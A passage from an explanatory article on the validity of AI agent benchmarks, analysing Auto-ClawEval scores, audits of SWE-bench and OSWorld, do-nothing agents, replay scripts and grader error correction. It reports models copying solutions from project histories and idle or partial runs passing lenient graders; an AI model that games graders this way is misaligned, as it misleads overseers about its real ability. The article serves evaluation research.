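In NemoClaw, Haiku scored about ten points higher than the best of the eight models in the first table. In the bare loop, it scored about the same as Anthropic's larger models, Sonnet and Opus. The larger models were therefore probably capable of earning some of the marks they lost, although Li and colleagues didn't test them in NemoClaw.

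Much of the range in scores comes from the harness, which complicates Li and colleagues' argument about headroom. They say completion ranges from 34% to 76% and treat the remainder as room for improvement. (On the full benchmark, the range is 35.5% to 74.2%; the higher maximum comes from a 104-task version.) Changing the harness moved the mean score by up to 15.8 points, compared with up to 15.2 for changing the model.

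A harness is part of the agent, so a low score with one harness can reflect a real weakness. PicoClaw, for example, might handle long conversations badly. However, ClawEnvKit's developers wrote the connections between the harnesses and the mock services. If one of those connections is faulty, the harness will do badly on the benchmark even if it works well with real email.

Scores on particular kinds of task help to separate these possibilities. Li and colleagues divided the tasks into 34 groups by the services involved, and published Haiku's mean score on each group in each harness. Five of the groups are especially informative. The last three columns of the table show CoPaw, NemoClaw and Hermes, the harnesses that received example commands.

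| Group | OpenClaw | Claude Code | NanoClaw | ZeroClaw | PicoClaw | CoPaw | NemoClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C02 | 47% | 43% | 41% | 40% | 48% | 70% | 88% | 73% |
| C03 | 49% | 52% | 48% | 45% | 52% | 74% | 90% | 71% |
| C04 | 54% | 55% | 50% | 55% | 58% | 86% | 86% | 75% |
| C16 | 15% | 71% | 68% | 35% | 10% | 45% | 22% | 57% |
| C25 | 33% | 36% | 42% | 30% | 25% | 19% | 33% | 12% |

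In C02, C03 and C04, the harnesses with example commands scored 70% to 90%, while the other five scored 40% to 58%. The harnesses with examples have no such lead in most of the other groups, so they can't simply be better overall. The examples probably supplied information about these services that the ordinary tool descriptions left out, such as how to write a valid request. If so, the other five scored low partly because of poor documentation.

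The same model scored 71% on C16 in Claude Code and 10% in PicoClaw, although Li and colleagues call C16 "consistently challenging" for all agents. The model can evidently do much of this work, and something about the PicoClaw harness or its connection lowers the score.

C25 is the hardest to interpret because no harness scored above 42%. The tasks may be difficult for Haiku, or they may be faulty in a way that affects every harness equally. Someone would have to read the tasks and the runs to find out.

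### Why did GPT-5-nano score higher than Claude Opus 4.6?

GPT-5-nano scored 54.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.4%, although few people would expect GPT-5-nano to be the better office assistant. It is a small, cheap model from August 2025, six months older than Opus. It also scored higher on the 104-task version.

The safety rules account for this reversal. Opus broke a safety rule in 12.7% of its runs (about 132 tasks), and GPT-5-nano in 6.7% (about 70). If Opus had broken rules only as often as GPT-5-nano, the scoring formula would give it about 55.8%, slightly more than the 55.2% it gives GPT-5-nano.

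Whether Opus's zeros were fair depends on which rules it broke. ClawEnvKit has two kinds of safety rule. One forbids a particular tool call, such as deleting a calendar event, and breaking it is usually a real mistake. The other forbids certain words in the agent's output. In the database recovery task, these include "password" and "api_key", because the agent is not supposed to reveal credentials. A careful report stating that the crash had not affected the password table would score zero. Models that write longer and more thorough reports might break the word rules more often, but the published results don't show how many violations were of each kind.

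The safety rules don't explain why the two models were so close on completion, at 49.7% and 48.9%. The models may be equally good at these tasks. A small model can match a large one on very easy tasks, but if all the tasks were that easy, both models should have completed nearly all of the work, and each missed about half. Equal ability could still explain the scores if most tasks are either easy for both models or too hard for both. Faulty tasks and graders would produce the same pattern.

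The limits on each run might also have held Opus back. Agents had at most 20 rounds of tool calls and 300 seconds per task, and at most 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) per response. The limit on rounds probably mattered little, since Haiku averaged only about four to six calls per task. The time limit could matter more for a large model, which usually responds more slowly. In the bare loop, an agent that runs out of time still gets credit for what it has done, but in the other harnesses it scores zero. The token limit could cut off a detailed report.

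Finally, both models may have lost marks because they sent requests in the wrong form. This would hide a difference in ability if the tool descriptions left out information that neither model could guess. Each explanation leads to a different prediction, and most would take little effort to test.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The safety rules penalized harmless wording | Many of Opus's zeros come from forbidden words in harmless sentences |
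| The limits cut Opus off | Many of its runs end at a limit, and its score rises when the limits are raised |
| The tool descriptions were incomplete | Scores rise, especially for Opus, when the descriptions list every parameter |
| The models are equally good at these tasks | Both complete the same tasks, and reviewers find that their failures on the others were genuine |
| The tasks or graders are faulty | People can't complete the tasks that both models failed, or they complete them and lose the same marks |

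### The search for false rejections

Li and colleagues looked for one kind of fault, the false rejection of valid but unexpected solutions. They inspected by hand all 52 runs with at least ten tool calls and a score below 0.4, reasoning that an agent that did this much work and still scored low might have found an alternative solution.

| Cause of the low score | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent used a wrong parameter name, and the service rejected the request | 43 |
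| The agent did not retry after an injected error | 5 |
| Other errors in carrying out the task | 4 |
| The grader penalized a valid alternative solution | 0 |

They conclude that "grading errors are not a source of noise in Auto-ClawEval". This goes well beyond the evidence. Even for runs of this kind, finding no false rejections in 52 cases doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate were about 5.6%, or roughly one run in eighteen, the chance of seeing none in 52 independent runs would still be 5% (0.944⁵² ≈ 0.05), so the result is compatible with a rate that high.

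The larger problem is that the 52 runs all had ten or more calls, which was unusual, since agents averaged about four to six per task. In the to-do task described earlier, an agent can fetch the whole list in one call and then write its report. If the grader wrongly rejected that report, the run would be too short to be among the 52.

The cutoff of 0.4 excludes most grading errors too. An agent with full marks for robustness and no safety violation scores 0.8 × completion + 0.2, which is below 0.4 only if completion is below 25%. A correct run would score that low only if the grader wrongly withheld more than three-quarters of the completion marks or wrongly set the score to zero for a safety violation. For example, an otherwise perfect to-do report that lists items by title would still score 0.84 if it lost the entire 20% for the identifier check. Errors of this size could lower the average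 on many tasks without any run meeting the criteria. The cutoff also leaves out runs that scored between 0.4 and 0.5, which count as failures under ClawEnvKit's default pass mark.

#### Wrong parameter names

In the study, 43 of the 52 runs failed because the agent used the wrong parameter names. A parameter is a labelled piece of information in a request, such as the recipient of an email. If the service requires the label "to" and the agent writes "recipient", the service rejects the request with error code 422, meaning it could not process the contents.

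Li and colleagues count all 43 as genuine failures by the agent. This is defensible because real services also reject badly formed requests, and a good agent should read the error and correct itself. The mock services use FastAPI, a framework that by default names the missing or invalid field in its reply. An agent that saw this information and still failed after ten or more calls was not very good at using tools.

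But the agents may have lacked information they needed. ClawEnvKit's validator checks that each tool in a new task has a real name and address, but none of its 12 format tests checks the parameters, so a task with missing or incorrect parameter names in its tool descriptions could enter the benchmark. This explanation would fit the results in groups C02 to C04, where the harnesses with example commands did much better.

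Li and colleagues also argue that the mock services have the same interfaces as the real ones, so an agent that can use one can use the other. Their description of the software doesn't support this. When ClawEnvKit creates a new service, the prompt specifies a simplified one with four to seven operations, all using the same type of request. The ready-made services also have few operations, with simple names. An agent that has learned the real Gmail interface from its documentation might use correct Gmail parameter names that don't work in the mock version.

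Repeating the 43 runs with a complete list of parameters in the tool descriptions would settle the matter. If the agents then succeed, the original scores mostly reflected poor documentation. If they keep making the same mistakes, Li and colleagues are right to blame the agents. Either way, the study counted only grading errors and had no category for faults in the task, such as a missing file or an incomplete tool description.

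### What audits of human-written benchmarks found

The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems, had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a reported fault in a public software project. The agent sees the report and the code, then writes a fix. The fix must pass all the hidden tests, which the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Some of these tests check that the fault is gone, and others check that the rest of the software still works.

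OpenAI audited the 138 problems, or 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems, or 82 of the 138:

- In 49, the tests demanded particular details of the solution that the problem description did not specify.
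- In 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.
- The other 7 had various other faults.

One problem was to make a diagram tool display the types of variables. The tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a programmer who solved the problem but chose a different name would fail. Another problem came from a code change that fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The tests checked all three, but only one was in the description.

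The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found difficult, not to all of SWE-bench Verified. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set. But the audit shows that among the problems a strong model fails, faults can be more common than fair difficulty. It also shows how easily reviewers miss faults. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified specifically to remove unfair problems, and three experts had approved each of the 500. By contrast, Auto-ClawEval's feasibility check is a single reading by one language model.

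Differences in method probably explain much of the contrast between 82 faulty problems in 138 and no false rejections in 52 runs. OpenAI selected problems that a model had repeatedly failed and looked for any fault in the description or the tests. Li and colleagues selected unusually long runs and looked only for valid solutions that the grader had penalized. The scoring also differs. A single unfair test fails an entire solution in SWE-bench Verified, whereas an unfair check in Auto-ClawEval usually removes only its share of the marks. Auto-ClawEval should therefore have fewer outright false rejections, but perhaps many small deductions.

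#### When models pass faulty tests

If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score on SWE-bench Verified would be 83.6%. Models have since scored higher. Digital Applied (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% in June 2026, and a model with that score must have passed at least 57 of the 82.

Some of these successes may be good guesses, since a capable programmer can sometimes predict what a project's developers would call a function. Others may come from memory. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

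Faulty tests can be hard to notice on an old public benchmark because models that have seen the solutions may pass them anyway. Auto-ClawEval's tasks were new when Li and colleagues ran them, so the models could not have remembered the answers. Memorization therefore did not inflate the scores, but any fault in a task had its full effect on them.

#### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks and withdraws the company's earlier recommendation of the benchmark. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its original software environment, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed all 286.

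The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so more tasks may be broken.

Many of the faults had also appeared in SWE-bench Verified, such as tests that required details missing from the instructions. Other tests made the benchmark too easy, because they covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers considered this poor coverage the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the review led by agents found it to be the main fault in 4.1%. A score on SWE-bench Pro can therefore be too low or too high, and the average score doesn't show which error is larger.

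An independent audit had similar results. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone who examined the whole set reported that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some tests required the exact class names that the original developers had used. This estimate doesn't count tests that are too lenient. Without those tests, OpenAI's two figures fall to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the independent range.

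The leading models nevertheless reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, and copying may explain more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' version histories.

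These findings don't show what share of Auto-ClawEval is faulty. SWE-bench Pro's tasks come from old discussions between programmers, and its tests were not meant to judge other people's solutions. ClawEnvKit, by contrast, writes the instruction and the grading rules together, which should make mismatches between them less common. Still, the requirement for identifiers in the to-do task is the same kind of fault as an unstated function name.

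An audit of Auto-ClawEval could follow OpenAI's method at a modest cost. The existing runs show which tasks had low scores with every model and harness. Agents with access to the mock services could investigate those tasks first. People would still need to review the results, since the engineers found 49 more broken SWE-bench Pro tasks than the agents and researcher did.

### Results from newer models

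Li and colleagues' results cover models from early 2026 and before. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several stronger generations of models, but there appear to be no published Auto-ClawEval scores for them. The Claw-Eval scores in Wizwand's *Real-World Agent on Claw-Eval* also date from March 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 80.6%, Claude Opus 4.6 79.3%, GLM-5 73% and MiniMax M2.7 70.7%. All four scored 21 to 27 points lower on Auto-ClawEval, so the gap between the two benchmarks is not unique to Opus.

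Some more recent evidence suggests that agents still have room to improve at this kind of work. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, describes tests of leading models and harnesses on everyday tasks based on patterns in real, anonymized conversations with AI systems. In November 2026, even the best agents fell short on some of these tasks. This makes it plausible that some of the failures on Auto-ClawEval reflected a lack of ability, but the results don't show how many.

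Running a current model on Auto-ClawEval would help show whether low scores come from lack of ability or faults in the test. If a much stronger model in the same loop completed most of the tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, the tasks it completed must be solvable, provided that it had not seen them in training and that someone read its solutions and found them correct. If several new models from different companies still failed the same tasks, faults in the benchmark would be the more likely explanation, and reviewers would know which tasks to check.

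## Can an agent score well without doing the task?

Faults in a benchmark can also raise scores. A grader that checks too little may pass an agent that hasn't done the task, and an agent may pass by repeating a stored solution that still works. Researchers have tested for lenient grading with an agent that does nothing, and for stored solutions with a script that replays recorded actions without looking at the screen.

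### An agent that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of specific questions for checking task validity and outcome validity. The questions include whether an agent could find the answers in its environment, whether it could pass by guessing, and whether a program can solve every task automatically. They used the checklist to assess the ten benchmarks mentioned earlier, and ran experiments to measure how much the faults they found changed the scores. For several of these benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, the developers had not reported what a trivial agent would score.

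On the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%, higher than the 35% of an agent based on GPT-4o. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something that the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, apply the rule and refuse, but the grader passed any agent that left the database unchanged in these tasks, so the empty responses passed them all. On the retail tasks, the same approach scored only 6%.

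This also affects the scores of agents that try to do the tasks. The airline set has 50 tasks, so 19 of them accept a run that does nothing. Suppose two agents each pass 25 tasks, scoring 50%. One might pass those 19 and only 6 (19%) of the 31 that require action. The other might pass 25 (81%) of the 31 and fail the other 19 by wrongly changing the database. Real agents are unlikely to differ this much, but the overall score wouldn't show it if they did.

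Zhu and colleagues also found lenient grading in other benchmarks. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors. The benchmark tested these programs on random numbers without varying the shape of the data or its layout in memory, which inflated the measured rate of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, the LLM judge accepted an empty reply when the expected answer was "N/A". This and other grading faults raised scores by up to 5.2 points.

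The most relevant case for generated tasks is CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. For one kind of attack, its grader looked for a certain command in the database log but didn't check whether the command had run. This inflated scores by 32.5 points. Many of ClawEnvKit's rules also look for a call in a log, so they could have a similar weakness.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later automated audit that reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks. Repairs then reduced the share of exploitable tasks to below 10% on four of the benchmarks.

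### Broken checks can also lower scores

OSWorld has the opposite problem because it can fail agents that did the task. It tests computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Some of its tasks use live websites, and its graders often find information by its position or label in a page's code. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post by one of the checklist's authors, describes a site that had removed the label "search-date". The grader still looked for that label, so it failed agents that had entered the right date.

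Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's section on the Chrome browser. They report that this lowered the score of an agent called UI-TARS on that section by 28 points. But 13 of 46 is 28%, so UI-TARS could have lost that much only if it would otherwise have completed all 13 tasks. That seems unlikely, since it scored only 40% on a later, repaired version of the whole benchmark. The 28 points are better read as the most an agent could have lost on that section. Across all 369 OSWorld tasks, the same 13 account for at most 3.5 points.

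Both kinds of error can occur in one benchmark. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-Bench task in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost in total. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306. The agent made every expected change to the database and correctly answered $708, but the grader failed it because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights.

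Wrong passes and wrong failures may partly cancel out in an average score, but they can still distort comparisons between agents. A benchmark that passes runs in which the agent does nothing and fails some correct answers favours cautious agents over capable ones.

### What has been repaired

uiuc-kang-lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* describes a released patch that stops a do-nothing agent from scoring 38% on τ-bench, and another for the 13 Chrome tasks. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a larger repair effort, in which about ten people spent roughly two months fixing more than 300 reported problems in OSWorld. They mostly changed the graders, to keep scores as comparable as possible.

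Many of the repairs dealt with correct solutions that the original authors had not anticipated. One task asks the agent to set the first two paragraphs of a document to double line spacing. An empty line separates them, and an agent might reasonably include it or leave it alone. The team had spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing OSWorld in 2024, but still missed problems like this.

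Other groups have removed or corrected faulty tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known faults in their grading or instructions, and the group offers a cleaned set of the other 26. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes WebArena-Verified, a repaired version of WebArena whose tasks and answers have been audited and whose graders give the same verdict each time. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguous instructions in the airline, retail and telecoms tasks, and added a set of banking tasks.

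An agent can still pass some tasks by doing nothing. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the official graders of 146 airline and banking tasks from this family of benchmarks. In 24 of the airline tasks, the reference solution doesn't change the database, and 23 of those have no other check that affects the score. An agent that does nothing gets full marks on all 23, or nearly half of the airline tasks. The test included banking tasks, which were added in the March release, so that release's corrections evidently didn't remove the weakness.

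An agent can also pass by doing the task incorrectly. On another 33 tasks, the graders rejected a run that did nothing but accepted at least one that was slightly wrong, for example because it skipped a required step. On average, they caught only 53% of these slightly wrong runs.

### A script that never looks at the screen

An agent can also pass by repeating actions that worked before. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta built an extreme example. They ran a leading model on each task and saved the clicks, taps and keystrokes from a successful run. A script of about one megabyte then replayed them in order. It never received an image of the screen, so it couldn't react to what happened.

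The researchers took the recordings from Claude Opus 4.6 for OSWorld and Gemini 3 Pro for MobileWorld, a set of Android phone tasks. For comparison, they did the same with Claude on DigiWorld, their own phone benchmark, which changes the apps' contents and appearance between runs.

| | OSWorld | MobileWorld | DigiWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 70.6% | 32.7% | 45.7% |
| Replay script | 71.1% | 41.5% | 6.9% |

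The script matched its source on OSWorld, where half a point is about two tasks, and did clearly better on MobileWorld. The MobileWorld result covers the 96 of the benchmark's 201 tasks that the researchers could run reliably, and the script's lead on them is about eight tasks.

The script can outperform the model it copies because the model doesn't always succeed at a task it is able to do. It might choose the right menu on one attempt and the wrong one on the next. The script keeps only a successful attempt, so it leaves out these occasional mistakes.

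#### Why replay success equals pass@k

D'Oro and colleagues prove that the script's expected score equals pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over the tasks. The proof assumes that the attempts are independent and that the benchmark is deterministic, meaning that each task always starts in the same state and the same actions always have the same result.

Let pᵢ be the model's chance of succeeding at task i on a single attempt. The argument has four steps:

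1. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − pᵢ, so the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.
2. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.
3. If there was a success, the script has a recording of it. The recording works again because the starting state and the effects of the actions are the same. If there was no success, the script has nothing to replay and fails.
4. The script's chance of passing task i is therefore also 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Averaging this over all tasks gives the expected replay score, which is pass@k by definition.

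If a benchmark has two tasks, and the model succeeds at task A half the time and at task B one time in five, the model's expected score on a single attempt is 35%. The table shows how the script's expected score depends on the number of attempts used to make the recordings.

| Attempts per task | Task A | Task B | Expected replay score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 48.8% | 68% |
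| 10 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 95% |

For three attempts, the figure for task A is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, and for task B it is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. The model has not improved at either task, and the script can only repeat the recording. With enough attempts, the script would approach 100% on every task that the model can ever solve and stay at zero on the rest.

The script gains nothing if there is only one attempt per task, or if the model always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. Either could help explain the near tie on OSWorld. Real benchmarks are also not perfectly deterministic. Programs load at different speeds and websites change, which lowers the script's score.

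The result also shows why pass@k is a poor measure for most agents. Researchers introduced it for programs written by language models, where someone can test ten candidates, keep the one that works and discard the other nine without harm. But if an office assistant sends an email to the wrong person, a later attempt can't undo it. Users mostly care how often an agent succeeds on the first attempt.

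#### How much the experiment shows about real agents

The replay experiment shows that no one can tell from a score on a fixed benchmark whether an agent worked out a solution or had stored it. It doesn't show that leading models pass OSWorld from memory. The script depended on a capable model to find each solution, and Claude Opus 4.6 could see the screen and respond to it.

Models that have trained on published tasks may fall somewhere in between. As described earlier, scores on SWE-bench Verified fell fairly modestly after researchers rewrote the software. This suggests that memory contributed to the scores, but much less than it does to a replay script's.

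### How DigiWorld defeats replay

DigiWorld has 15 hand-built Android apps for activities such as banking, shopping and booking flights. Its 387 scenarios are templates, such as "Send $<amount> to <recipient>". The benchmark fills in the blanks, then varies three features of the app independently:

- **Data:** the user might have 3 contacts or 50.
- **Appearance:** the colours, fonts and spacing change.
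- **Starting state:** the app might open on the home screen or in the settings.

Each app has about ten versions of each feature. Combined with varying amounts, names and other details, these give more than 3.2 million configurations. A recorded tap on the third contact may now open the wrong person's page or miss the list. The script's remaining 6.9% came from simple tasks such as logging out, where the button is always in the same place.

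The variation also affects agents that do look at the screen. D'Oro and colleagues found that Claude's success rate differed by an average of 16 points between configurations that differed only in appearance, and 17 points between those that differed only in their data. Some of this is chance, because an agent's results vary even in identical conditions. Still, a benchmark with only one version of each task could give a misleading impression of how well an agent handles other versions.

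#### The design principles

D'Oro and colleagues built DigiWorld to follow five principles, whose initials spell PRISM. They rated ten earlier benchmarks against these principles and found that none met all five. The comparison isn't independent, since the same team wrote the principles and built the benchmark that satisfies them. But each principle addresses a recognizable fault, and they are useful for judging generated benchmarks too.

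| Principle | In DigiWorld | In Auto-ClawEval |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged verification: the grader checks the software's internal state | Database queries compare the app before and after the run | Rules read a log of the agent's calls, and an LLM judge assesses the rest |
| Realistic environments | Full apps modelled on real ones | Simplified services with a few operations each |
| Integrity-checked configurations | Programs check that each configuration is consistent, possible and not already complete | Format and coverage tests, plus one reading by a model |
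| Sandboxed execution: the environment is isolated and can be reset | Self-contained apps with a saved starting state | Mock services replace real accounts |
| Multifactorial variability: several features change independently | Data, appearance, starting state and task details vary | Tasks differ from one another, but each has fixed data |

The integrity checks help ensure that each variation of a task can be completed. If a task is to send $200, for instance, a program confirms that the account holds at least that much. Without these checks, many of the 3.2 million combinations could be impossible, and agents would lose marks for failing them.

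DigiWorld also runs the grader on the app before the agent has done anything, and excludes the configuration if the task already counts as complete. The same check would have caught the 23 airline tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. But deleting those tasks would remove tests of whether the agent knows when to refuse, which is an important ability in customer service. A better fix would be to require evidence of the refusal, such as a message that gives the correct reason.

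Similarly, about 8% of OSWorld's tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent has to say so, according to Epoch AI. An agent that called every task impossible would presumably pass these. Benchmark developers could report the scores of an agent that does nothing and one that always refuses, so that readers know how much of a score an agent can get without doing the tasks.

### Variation does not fix a weak grading rule

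A generator can vary tasks on a much larger scale than human authors can. If it writes new tasks with new data for every evaluation, a recording from an earlier run is nearly useless. Auto-ClawEval loses this advantage once its tasks are public, because each task's data are fixed and an agent could store a good report for it. The errors that the mock services inject might interrupt a recorded series of calls, but they wouldn't change the right answer.

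New data stop an agent from reusing a memorized answer on another task, but they don't stop it from exploiting a weak grading rule. In the calendar task, a single email satisfies the rule about reminders. Other generated tasks that require several emails probably have the same weakness, since the generator's rules tend not to count calls. An agent that always sent one email would get the marks wherever the generator used such a rule, even if the names, dates and events were different in every task.

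Partial credit causes a smaller problem. An agent that did nothing on the to-do task would earn 10% of the completion marks for not writing "deleted", and would score 0.28 overall if the formula gave it full marks for robustness. This is still a clear fail, but an idle agent's score could vary between tasks.

The tasks in a human-written benchmark can also share a weakness. Zhang, Bai and colleagues examined 500 tasks in MCP-Atlas, a test of how well agents use tools, and all of them rely on one LLM judge. When they gave the judge identical input twice, its verdict changed on 72 tasks. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, but it passed values 6% off on 40 tasks and failed values 4% off on 100. Adding more tasks with the same judge would produce more of these errors.

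Some evidence suggests that machine-written graders are more likely to be too strict than too lenient. Zhang, Bai and colleagues had the model GLM-5.2 write graders for 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, using several harnesses. With their own harness, Veritas, the graders rejected an idle run on 97% of the tasks, but accepted the official reference solution on only 45%. The official graders were more often too lenient. These results may not carry over to ClawEnvKit, because the Terminal-Bench graders give only a pass or fail, whereas ClawEnvKit adds up partial marks, so an agent can benefit from one lenient rule even if the others are strict.

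Shared rules are at least easier to repair. The OSWorld team had to work through about 300 separate problems, whereas ClawEnvKit's developers could add a check that every intended recipient got an email and then regenerate the affected tasks. They would then have to rerun the agents, because scores from the old and new versions would not be comparable. OSWorld already has this problem, and Epoch AI warns that the benchmark's continual updates make the value of comparisons over time uncertain.

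## How can grading errors be measured and corrected for?

Repairing a benchmark can take months and makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. The alternative is to keep the grader, measure how often it is wrong, and adjust the scores. This requires an audit, in which people review a sample of runs and decide, independently of the grader, whether the agent completed the task in each one.

### Auditing a grader

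The easiest test is to run an agent that does nothing, as the Agentic Benchmark Checklist recommends. Any task it passes needs a stricter grader.

The next step is to give the grader a solution known to be correct. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write graders for 222 agent tasks, then tested the graders on 4,993 correct and incorrect solutions that the models had not seen. Depending on the model, the graders accepted only 21% to 70% of the correct solutions, but rejected 79% to 96% of the incorrect ones. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed in detail, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from graders that rejected every solution, a fault that testing each grader on one correct solution would have revealed.

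In a banking task, for example, GPT-6 Astra wrote a grader with a list of permitted tools but left out a harmless one that looks up past disputes, so the grader rejected all nine correct solutions. The model had never confirmed that a complete correct solution would pass.

A grader might also accept the known solution but reject every other correct one. Testing correct variants, such as a to-do report that lists items by title, can reveal this. For Auto-ClawEval, someone would have to write all of these solutions, because ClawEnvKit doesn't produce any. Auto-ClawEval's graders may be better than those in VerifierBench, because ClawEnvKit's generator also writes the task, while the models in VerifierBench saw only what an agent attempting the task would see.

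These tests use extreme cases. To measure how often the grader errs on ordinary runs, people have to grade random samples of the runs it passed and the runs it failed, without seeing its verdicts. ClawEnvKit's developers inspected 52 low-scoring runs, which could not reveal any false acceptances. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its audit of 150 failed runs. False acceptances and false rejections can both be common. When experts labelled the runs of web agents for *AgentRewardBench* (2025), they found that the benchmarks' fixed rules had recognized only 55.9% of the successful runs, and that at least 30% of the runs each LLM judge passed were failures.

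*Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, followed most of this procedure. Its rule-based graders and its LLM judge both rejected every empty run. The rules passed every human demonstration, and the judge passed 97.8% of them. A person then graded 120 of the 3,759 agent runs from screenshots and logs. The judge's agreement with the person was 0.84 and the rules' was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The rules were slightly less reliable than the judge on real runs, even though they had made no errors on the empty runs and demonstrations.

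#### From the sample to the error rates

Suppose a grader passed 600 of an agent's 1,000 runs. People grade 100 of the passes and 100 of the failures, and find that the agent did the task in 98 of the passes and 37 of the failures. Scaling these results up to all 1,000 runs gives the following estimates.

| | Did the task | Did not do it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passed | 588 | 12 | 600 |
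| Grader failed | 148 | 252 | 400 |
| Total | 736 | 264 | 1,000 |

The agent therefore did the task in about 73.6% of its runs, although its score was 60%. The table also gives the grader's two error rates, which statisticians usually express as their opposites:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of runs that did the task that the grader passes. Here it is 588/736, or 80%, so the false rejection rate is 20%.
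- **Specificity** is the share of runs that did not do the task that the grader fails. Here it is 252/264, or 95%, so the false acceptance rate is 5%.

The scaling is necessary because the sample, unlike the full set, contains as many failures as passes. Without scaling, the sensitivity would appear to be 98/135, or 73%.

An audit of this kind measures outcome validity only, so the people grading the runs should also record whether each task was possible.

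### The correction formula

The table already gives the corrected score for the audited agent. The error rates are useful because they may also apply to unaudited agents.

Let θ be the share of runs in which an agent really did the task, and p the share that the grader passed. The passes consist of good runs that the grader accepted and bad runs that it wrongly accepted:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

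Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for scores from LLM judges.

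The same observed score can mean quite different things. Here is an observed 60% under two graders:

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Calculation | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.55 / 0.75 | 73% |
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.40 / 0.75 | 53% |

Sensitivity and specificity average 87.5% for both graders, so a developer who reported only that average would leave a 20-point difference unexplained.

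A strict grader can raise the scores of weak agents while lowering those of strong ones. If the grader rejects 20% of successful runs and accepts 5% of failed ones, an agent that succeeds in 10% of its runs would score 12.5%, because the grader would wrongly accept more runs than it wrongly rejects. It would overrate any agent with a true success rate below 20% and underrate any agent above that, giving a perfect agent only 80%.

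The share of failed runs that were really successes, 37% in the audit, depends on the agent, so it can't be reliably used to correct another agent's score. If a weaker agent succeeded in 20% of 1,000 runs, the same grader would fail 800 of the runs, and only 40 of those 800 (5%) would really be successes. Lee and colleagues show that corrections based on such shares become biased when the true success rate changes. The formula remains valid as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

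The formula is for graders that only pass or fail a run. ClawEnvKit gives partial marks, so an auditor could apply the formula to the share of runs above the pass mark, or to each yes-or-no check separately.

### How certain is the corrected score?

An audit of a few hundred runs gives only approximate error rates, and the corrected score inherits their uncertainty. Lee and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty in one expression for the variance of the corrected score:

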